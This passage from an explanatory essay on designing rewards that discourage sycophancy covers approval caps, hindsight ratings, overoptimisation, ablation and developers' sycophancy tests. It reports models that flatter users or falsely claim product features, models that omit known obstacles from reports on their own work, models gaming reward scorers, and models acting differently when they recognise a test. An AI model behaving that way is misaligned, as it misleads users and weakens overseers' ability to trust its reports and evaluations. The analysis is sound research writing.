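Q is the reward from the other scores, a is approval, μ is the weight on approval, and c is the cap on approval. With the grounding-heavy café weights and no cap, B ranks above A once μ exceeds 0.32. If c is 0.5, B's approval counts as 0.5 instead of 0.85, and μ has to exceed 1.07. If c is 0.35, all three café answers reach the cap, so approval has no effect on their ranking. Low approval still counts against an answer so rude or confusing that its score falls below 0.35.

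The cap should therefore be no higher than the approval that a correct, courteous but unwelcome answer usually gets. Expert review can provide this figure, because the experts will have identified such answers. A higher cap would still reward making bad news more welcome, which carries risks.

Normalising each score separately would undo most of the cap's protection. With a cap of 0.5, the approval scores of A, B and C become 0.35, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing by their small standard deviation widens the gap between A and B to 2.12, only slightly less than the 2.39 without a cap. The designer would need to leave the capped score on its original scale.

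Han and colleagues used fixed weights, so they did not test how a cap would perform. They do recommend a related approach, using their heart model to block any release that would reduce hearts, alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. A release must then meet a minimum level of approval but gets no credit for exceeding it. However, if the current model flatters people, a more honest replacement might fail the test because it flatters them less.

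### Raters who did not write the prompt

The person who asks a question is often the worst judge of an answer that contradicts them. Any rater may find an answer kinder if it endorses a false belief, but the person who wrote the prompt is also more likely to hold that belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, though they did not test it, that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent people.

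Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 40% of the time. When users who hold the belief rate answers to their own prompts, the agreeing answer wins 70% of comparisons. With independent raters, it wins 43% if one in ten shares the belief and 58% if six in ten do. Independent raters would therefore help least with popular misconceptions, unless the developer chose raters who knew the subject.

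Ratings from people other than the user wouldn't remove the preference for kindness either. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who only imagined being at fault in a quarrel still gave higher ratings to responses that endorsed them. Raters may do better if they judge as outsiders, without imagining themselves in the user's place. To test this directly, researchers could have users and strangers rate the same pairs of answers, then train a reward model on each set of ratings.

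Strangers who rate an answer don't know what the user was trying to do, and that knowledge was the reason for consulting users. They would also need permission to read private conversations. A sensible division is to ask strangers whether the answer is right and the user whether it was usable.

### Judging after the consequences

Another approach keeps the user as the judge but changes when they judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating is partly a prediction. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice before the television arrives is rating the television they expect. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating estimate

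immediate: E[ U | what the user believes after the conversation ]
hindsight: E[ U | what follows from the user's decision ]

If users rate a model before they know how a purchase will turn out, the model can raise its rating by making them more optimistic, even if the purchase turns out badly. If they rate it afterwards, the model can raise its rating only by leading them to a decision with a better outcome.

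Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes, because waiting for real ones is slow and letting people suffer bad ones to collect data is hard to justify. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a customer on three products. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, such as screen resolution, but the customer has to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B plays the customer. It decides what to buy, is told whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, and only then picks the better of two conversations. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice and trained smaller Llama models on them. For comparison, they trained other models on judgements made before the outcome.

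When models were trained on immediate feedback, simulated customers grew more satisfied as training went on, but they benefited less. One of these models claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, though neither did. The model trained with hindsight said that none of the products had it.

People took part in the evaluation but did not supply the training feedback. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants, who each shopped in one of ten scenarios with one of the two models. They rated the service, found out whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying 500 when 400 would have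 been enough gave a utility of 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have found no meaningful difference between the models. Yet customers of the model trained on immediate feedback would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. In this setting, the hindsight model's honesty led to almost no loss of immediate user approval.

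That may not hold for harder advice. Whether a screen has 8K resolution is a factual question, and the customer has no emotional stake in the answer. The model also had little sycophancy of other kinds to unlearn from shopping conversations. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the hindsight model scored 0.667.

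The method also depends on the simulator. Liang and colleagues point out that if the simulator doesn't see the conversation, what the chatbot says can't directly make the simulator's predictions more favorable. But the chatbot can still learn which decisions the simulator wrongly predicts will go well, and steer users towards them.

A simulator could show a café owner who followed answer B that after a year the shop had earned back 36,000 of the 90,000 euros it cost to open. It could also show an owner who followed answer A what the lease would have led to, which the owner could never learn from experience. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so good advice against buying got no credit for how it turned out. A simulation based on the owner's figures mostly repeats the calculation that a grounding scorer should already make. A simulation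 that forecasts trade on a new street would add more information but could easily be wrong.

There is little evidence about real delayed ratings. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, gave eight people a browser extension that prompted them to rate a chatbot's answers, and to rate them again when they opened an email on a similar subject. In two weeks it collected 71 pairs of ratings, an average of 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those 40. Relying on ChatGPT, one participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it was no longer in force.

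Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not be after a standard correction for testing five kinds of rating. Most of the conversations were about homework, and an email on the same subject doesn't show that anyone had acted on the answer. Repeated surveys may also have made people more critical, and one participant said that the surveys had drawn attention to how affirming the chatbot was. The study shows that developers can collect later judgements from ordinary users, but it is too small to show how much those judgements would change a reward.

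### Long-term satisfaction and retention

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is a better aim than immediate approval, but the announcement included no definition of how to measure it. Users who rate a particular answer later can take its outcome into account, but a general survey of how people feel about ChatGPT mostly won't capture such outcomes, because few people will connect their mood with advice they received months ago.

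Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, is the easiest long-term measure to collect. Han and colleagues found that when the share of thumbs-down on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 7% lower. If unwelcome corrections cause some of those thumbs-downs, a company that maximises retention has a reason to avoid making such corrections. Han and colleagues also warn that retention is hard to model because it may have little to do with any particular response.

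More importantly, people return for reasons other than having benefited. An owner who follows answer A may have no more questions about the second shop, while one who follows answer B will soon need help with staff, suppliers and debts, so rewarding retention would favour the answer that caused the trouble. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement made people more likely to say they would ask again and less willing to repair their relationships. Anthropic lists "fostering excessive engagement" next to sycophancy among the things its Claude models should avoid.

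Retention is still useful as a warning. If many people leave after an update, something may be wrong, and a developer can investigate without rewarding the model for keeping them.

### Written principles and the charge of paternalism

Both companies have published documents that reject pleasing users as the goal. According to The Decoder, the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, warned against acting like "a sponge that doles out praise". In March 2026, OpenAI called the Spec a "north star" and released tests of how closely its models follow it. The Spec therefore states aims, and the GPT-4o update came only two months after the warning about praise.

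Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it also uses in training. The document distinguishes helpfulness from "pleasing the user", and Claude is meant to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It treats honesty as part of being ethical, which generally takes priority over being helpful. Neither company's principle determines how much a thumbs-up should count in a reward.

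One objection is that discounting users' ratings is paternalistic, because it puts the developer's judgement in place of what adults have said they like. "Long-term flourishing" could also become an excuse for lecturing people or imposing the developer's values. Askell and colleagues recognise this danger and want Claude to treat people as capable of deciding what is good for them, and to care for them "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

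The objection is strong for matters of taste, values and acceptable risk, which is a good reason to let users choose the tone and length of the answers they get. It is much weaker for facts. Telling the owner that the shop would take thirty months to pay for itself leaves the decision with the owner, whereas a false estimate interferes with it. Hindsight ratings also leave the judgement with the user rather than an expert. In the shopping study, the buyers themselves decided to return what they had bought.

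A rating used in training also affects people other than the rater. The owner is entitled to ask for encouragement, but that doesn't justify making the model more encouraging to everyone else who asks about a lease. Individual settings can give the owner that encouragement without changing the reward.

Respecting users does limit how long a model should keep objecting. Askell and colleagues describe a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then try to fix the bug as asked. Likewise, if the café owner replies that thirty months is acceptable and asks for help with the lease, the best answer gives that help, and a reward that still favoured warnings would be wrong.

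## How a weighting is checked

A designer can test a set of weights before training a model on it by doing little more than scoring some existing answers. Later checks take more work and compute. During training, someone has to read answers and run extra judges, and comparing finished models requires several training runs.

### Pairs with a known order

The first test uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that experts have already ranked. The scorers rate both answers, the software combines the scores, and the designer counts how often the better answer gets the higher reward.

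The café answers A and B form one such pair, with A correct but unwelcome and B pleasing but wrong. If the set contained only pairs like this, a reward that penalized all agreement would rank every pair correctly. The designer therefore also needs prompts where the user is right and the worse answer contradicts them or is vague. These prompts would reveal the overcorrection described earlier, where a heavy penalty from a detector that flags all agreement ranks the vague answer C above a correct confirmation of a sound plan.

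An expert can make a pair by writing a sound answer and then changing one detail, such as the payback time. If the reward scores the altered copy higher, the designer knows which change caused it. But such pairs are easier to judge than real ones. The judge that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested nearly always spotted a damaged copy of a good answer, but did little better than chance when the two answers also differed in style. The set should therefore also include answers that models wrote freely and experts ranked.

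The designer should measure accuracy separately for each kind of pair. Suppose a set has 150 pairs in which the truth is welcome and 50 in which it isn't. A reward that orders all of the first group and half of the second correctly gets 87.5% overall, even though it does no better than chance when the truth is unwelcome. With only 50 pairs, the true rate for the second group could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%, so it helps to collect more pairs of that kind than their share of real requests would suggest.

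Known pairs contain only mistakes that somebody thought of. To look for others, the designer can have the starting model write 64 answers to each prompt and read the one with the highest reward. This selects for high reward as training does, but less strongly. Keeping the best of n answers moves the policy by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for 64 answers. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that reinforcement learning usually moves it much further. An exploit that appears among the 64 answers will almost certainly appear in training, but training may also produce exploits that this check misses.

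### Varying the weights

The next check is whether changing the weights changes the order of the answers. The table shows A's lead over B in the café example as weight moves away from grounding.

| Weight taken from grounding | Given to actionability | Given to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

Moving 0.2 of the weight from grounding to actionability puts B ahead by 0.02. Moving the same amount to safety only halves A's lead, because A is also the safer answer. The designer therefore needs to think hard about how to weight grounding against actionability, since a disagreement between experts there could decide which answer training favours. A disagreement about grounding and safety would not change the result for this pair.

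With five or six scores there are too many such moves to try by hand. People who build composite indices of countries or universities instead draw thousands of random sets of weights, recompute the index for each, and report how far each country or university moves in the ranking. For the café, suppose the designer multiplies each of the four weights by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, then rescales them to add up to one. B overtakes A in about one draw in 3,800. If the designer instead treats every possible set of weights as equally likely, B wins 35% of the time. The result depends on how wrong the weights might plausibly be, so the designer should settle that range before seeing the results.

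The scores can be wrong too. If the grounding scorer misses half of B's fault and gives B 0.6 instead of 0.3, B wins in about 9% of draws from the narrower range, over 300 times as often as before. In this example, A is much less likely to stay ahead despite fairly large errors in the weights if the grounding scorer is also wrong. Improving the scorer would be a better use of time than adjusting weights by a few hundredths.

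The designer can read every pair of answers in the test set whose order changes in more than, say, one draw in twenty. Some pairs will be nearly equal in merit, and their order should change easily. The worrying pairs are those where experts had no doubt which answer was better.

### Reading the answers during training

Training optimizes the total reward, so the total nearly always rises. The designer has to plot each score separately to see which ones fell. With the grounding-heavy weights, the total still rises by 0.015 if grounding falls by 0.1 and clarity rises by 0.25.

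The same page of plots should also include the spread of each score within groups of answers (which determines its effective influence), the refusal rate, the divergence from the starting policy, and the length of the answers. Length is the easiest to measure and often the most informative. When Lu and Jiang's news summaries collapsed to a few words, a designer watching only the faithfulness score would have thought training was going well.

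Plots can't reveal a fault that no scorer measures, so someone has to read the answers. It is best to start with the highest-scoring ones, because training pushes the model towards them and a scorer's mistakes collect there. Lambert gives two examples of what a reader might find. One is the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score because of a quirk in how the reward model was trained, which is obvious at a glance. The other is long, confident prose that scores well without being more helpful, which can fool a reader in a hurry.

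It also helps to read answers on which the scorers disagree sharply, such as those with high clarity and low grounding, and to count phrases that have become more common. A word count could have caught the goodbyes of Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions early in training. A slightly warmer tone across every answer is harder to catch this way, and comparing a few ordinary answers from before and after training may show it better than reading the extreme cases.

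The remaining check is a judge that plays no part in training, like the second scoring model in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. This held-out judge should differ from the training judge as much as possible. It should use a different underlying model and different instructions, and have access to the evidence when it scores grounding. Two judges trained on ratings from the same kind of people may both favour agreement, in which case both scores will rise as the model becomes more sycophantic. The held-out judge gradually becomes part of the optimisation if the team repeatedly uses it to decide when to stop training or which weights to keep. The final comparison needs new prompts and some human experts.

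### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means raising a measured reward past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised model does earn higher rewards on new prompts, but the reward is an imperfect measure of quality, so adding more training prompts doesn't fix the problem.

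The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI. Measuring quality with people at every step would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and scored its answers with the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Gold scores were higher when the smaller reward models had more parameters or more training comparisons.

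For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d · (α − β log d), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is not the penalty for drift). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is about 20, but someone who saw only the small model's score would have no reason to stop there. The score drops to 1.40 at a divergence of 60, and at about 150 the model is no better than when it started.

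Researchers disagree about how much the penalty for drift helps. Lambert says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence but requires more training steps. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup the penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping earlier. Either way, the designer needs an outside measure to know where to stop. Lambert also lists larger policies, different optimisers and averaging over several reward models as partial remedies, and argues that no method can remove overoptimisation entirely while the reward is a learned model.

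These experiments are old, and a gold reward model can't reveal errors it shares with the people whose judgements it imitates. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues (2025) is closer to the problem of user approval and found a similar split, in which simulated customers grew more satisfied but benefited less.

Combining several scorers doesn't automatically make a reward safer. In a weighted sum, points the model gains by exploiting one scorer make up for points it loses on the others, so the weakest scorer can do damage in proportion to its influence.

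### Removing one term at a time

After training, the team can measure what each part of the reward contributed by removing it and training again, a method called ablation. Mohsin and colleagues did this with their five-term reward against sycophancy. A five-term reward needs six training runs, one with all the terms and five with one term removed. The team should repeat each run with different random seeds, since two runs with identical reward weights can differ by a few points.

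Testing each change separately before combining them can give the opposite answer to removing one change at a time from the combination. In 2025, OpenAI described its usual practice as testing many small adjustments independently, combining them in one model and evaluating the result. In the earlier example, three changes that each favour B by 0.06 all pass when tested separately, but together they put B ahead. Removing any one from the combination puts A back in front by 0.04, so the team can see that each change matters.

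Ablation can also mislead when two terms have the same effect. The grounding-heavy café weights with a sycophancy penalty of 0.2 and no approval score are an example.

| Terms in the reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| No sycophancy penalty | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| No grounding | 0.485 | 0.355 |
| Neither | 0.485 | 0.535 |

A still scores higher than B if either the grounding term or the sycophancy term is removed, so a designer who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither was needed, even though B scores higher when both are removed. Overlapping terms like these should therefore also be removed together.

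Removing one term gives the others more influence, because GRPO rescales whatever differences remain. If clarity improves after the team drops the safety score, the safety score may have been holding it back, or clarity may now count for more. The comparison should also use a measure other than the missing term. A model that never trained on a score will usually do worse on it, which shows that training works but is little evidence of whether the term helped users.

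### Accuracy and approval in one table

The team will usually have several models trained on different weightings and must pick one. Suppose it tests three on questions with known answers, and the user would welcome the truth in 80% of them. The approval figures are based on the invented chances of a thumbs-up from the four café cases, raised by five percentage points in every case for the courteous model.

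| Model | Accuracy, truth welcome | Accuracy, truth unwelcome | Accuracy overall | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 74.4% |
| More agreeable | 92% | 60% | 85.6% | 78.5% |
| More courteous | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 79.4% |

Both new models are more popular than the current one, by similar amounts. One is simply more pleasant, and the other has begun telling people what they hope to hear. An A/B test that records only approval can't show which is which. In a small test the two would look the same, and a larger test would measure the 78.5% and the 79.4% more precisely without showing the reason for either.

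Average accuracy is not enough either. The agreeable model's accuracy falls by 30 points on unwelcome truths but only 4.4 points overall, partly because it does slightly better on welcome truths. A team that sees only the overall drop might accept it in exchange for happier users. If the team reports accuracy separately for the two kinds of question, with approval beside it, it can see how much accuracy it loses for the extra approval.

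An A/B test on approval ends before most users learn whether the advice was good, and its average can hide the fact that a model flatters a small group of users. The test is still the best way to learn whether real people find a model rude, slow or confusing, which fixed test questions measure badly.

### Sycophancy tests in current system cards

Developers publish some of their checks in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says sycophancy fell markedly from Sonnet 4.6, while "wet blanket" responses, the opposite fault, rose slightly. Reporting both is good practice because a developer can nearly always lower one by raising the other.

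But a comparison with the previous model doesn't show how sycophantic the new one is. In the independent test by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggestions far more often than Claude Opus 5 did. Both findings can be true, and Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 falls short of its more capable recent models on alignment.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests a model in thousands of simulated scenarios. External evaluators, including the research organisation METR, also tested it before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes its results on user wellbeing, bias and integrity as broadly comparable to Opus 5's, and it was slightly more even-handed on political prompts. An overall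 audit score covers many kinds of behaviour, so a good score is weak evidence about sycophancy in particular.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a seven-point safety overview that covers cyber capabilities, jailbreaks, misaligned actions and the monitoring of the model's reasoning, but does not mention sycophancy. The card does report on related behaviour, with better results on emotional reliance among users under 18 and a model less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. These tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so their error rates don't estimate how often a fault occurs in ordinary use. Published figures also need checking, as OpenAI later corrected Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

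It is less clear whether a bad sycophancy result would stop a release. Before OpenAI promised in 2025 to let behaviour problems block a launch, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. For Astra, it introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. But OpenAI presents these tests as part of its protection against harmful cyber actions, so it doesn't follow that excessive agreement would also block internal use.

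A later release suggests that developers treat a moderate regression as something to disclose. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is different from sycophancy, but it also gives users too favorable a picture. OpenAI released the models anyway, though test results can change a model before launch. After finding that the two models had become easier to jailbreak, OpenAI adjusted their refusals of high-risk requests.

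Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). An automated investigator looked at the model's internal activity during the behavioural audit. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%.

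cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in either direction. The objection bears on sycophancy tests because many of them look artificial. A user who announces a false belief about a well-known fact, with no reason to bring it up, is an obvious plant. A model that recognised the plant might correct it more firmly than it would correct a café owner. Nobody has shown that this happens with these models, but it is a reason to build tests from realistic conversations.

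### What outsiders can test

OpenAI gave no reward weights in its account of the GPT-4o update, and the Astra card's section on training describes reinforcement learning only generally, without listing any reward terms. Researchers do publish weights for their experiments. Meta's study of hearts is unusual in giving them for versions of a chatbot that real people used, though these weights are for that experiment, not for whatever Meta AI runs on today.

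To check a weighting, an outsider would need both the weights and the scorers, or at least the scorers' results on a set of known pairs. A sycophancy penalty of 0.2 could be decisive or nearly useless, depending on how well the detector works and how much the other scores vary.

Behaviour is easier to test. Yang and colleagues used three public benchmarks that researchers can adapt to any model they can send prompts to. One used 500 maths and 500 medical questions to test whether models abandon correct answers. Another, ELEPHANT, includes a test of moral judgement that needs no answer key. The test uses 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts, and each pair tells the same quarrel from both sides. A model that clears the narrator both times has sided with whoever was speaking. Some quarrels are nobody's fault, so it is fair for a model to clear both narrators in a few cases, but a high rate is hard to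 justify.

Such tests can show that a model is sycophantic without showing why. The cause might be an approval score, the examples the model learned to imitate, or the system prompt, which a company can change at short notice. An outsider testing a commercial chatbot should therefore record the date and version, and test both the app and the bare model where possible.

Outsiders need more than the finished model to trace the cause. Yang and colleagues relied on released copies of the model from each stage of training and on access to most of the training data. When a developer releases its reward model, outsiders can also run the known-order pairs on it directly, as Shapira and colleagues did with three open ones. This shows whether the reward model scores a pleasing mistake above the better answer before anyone uses it to train another model.
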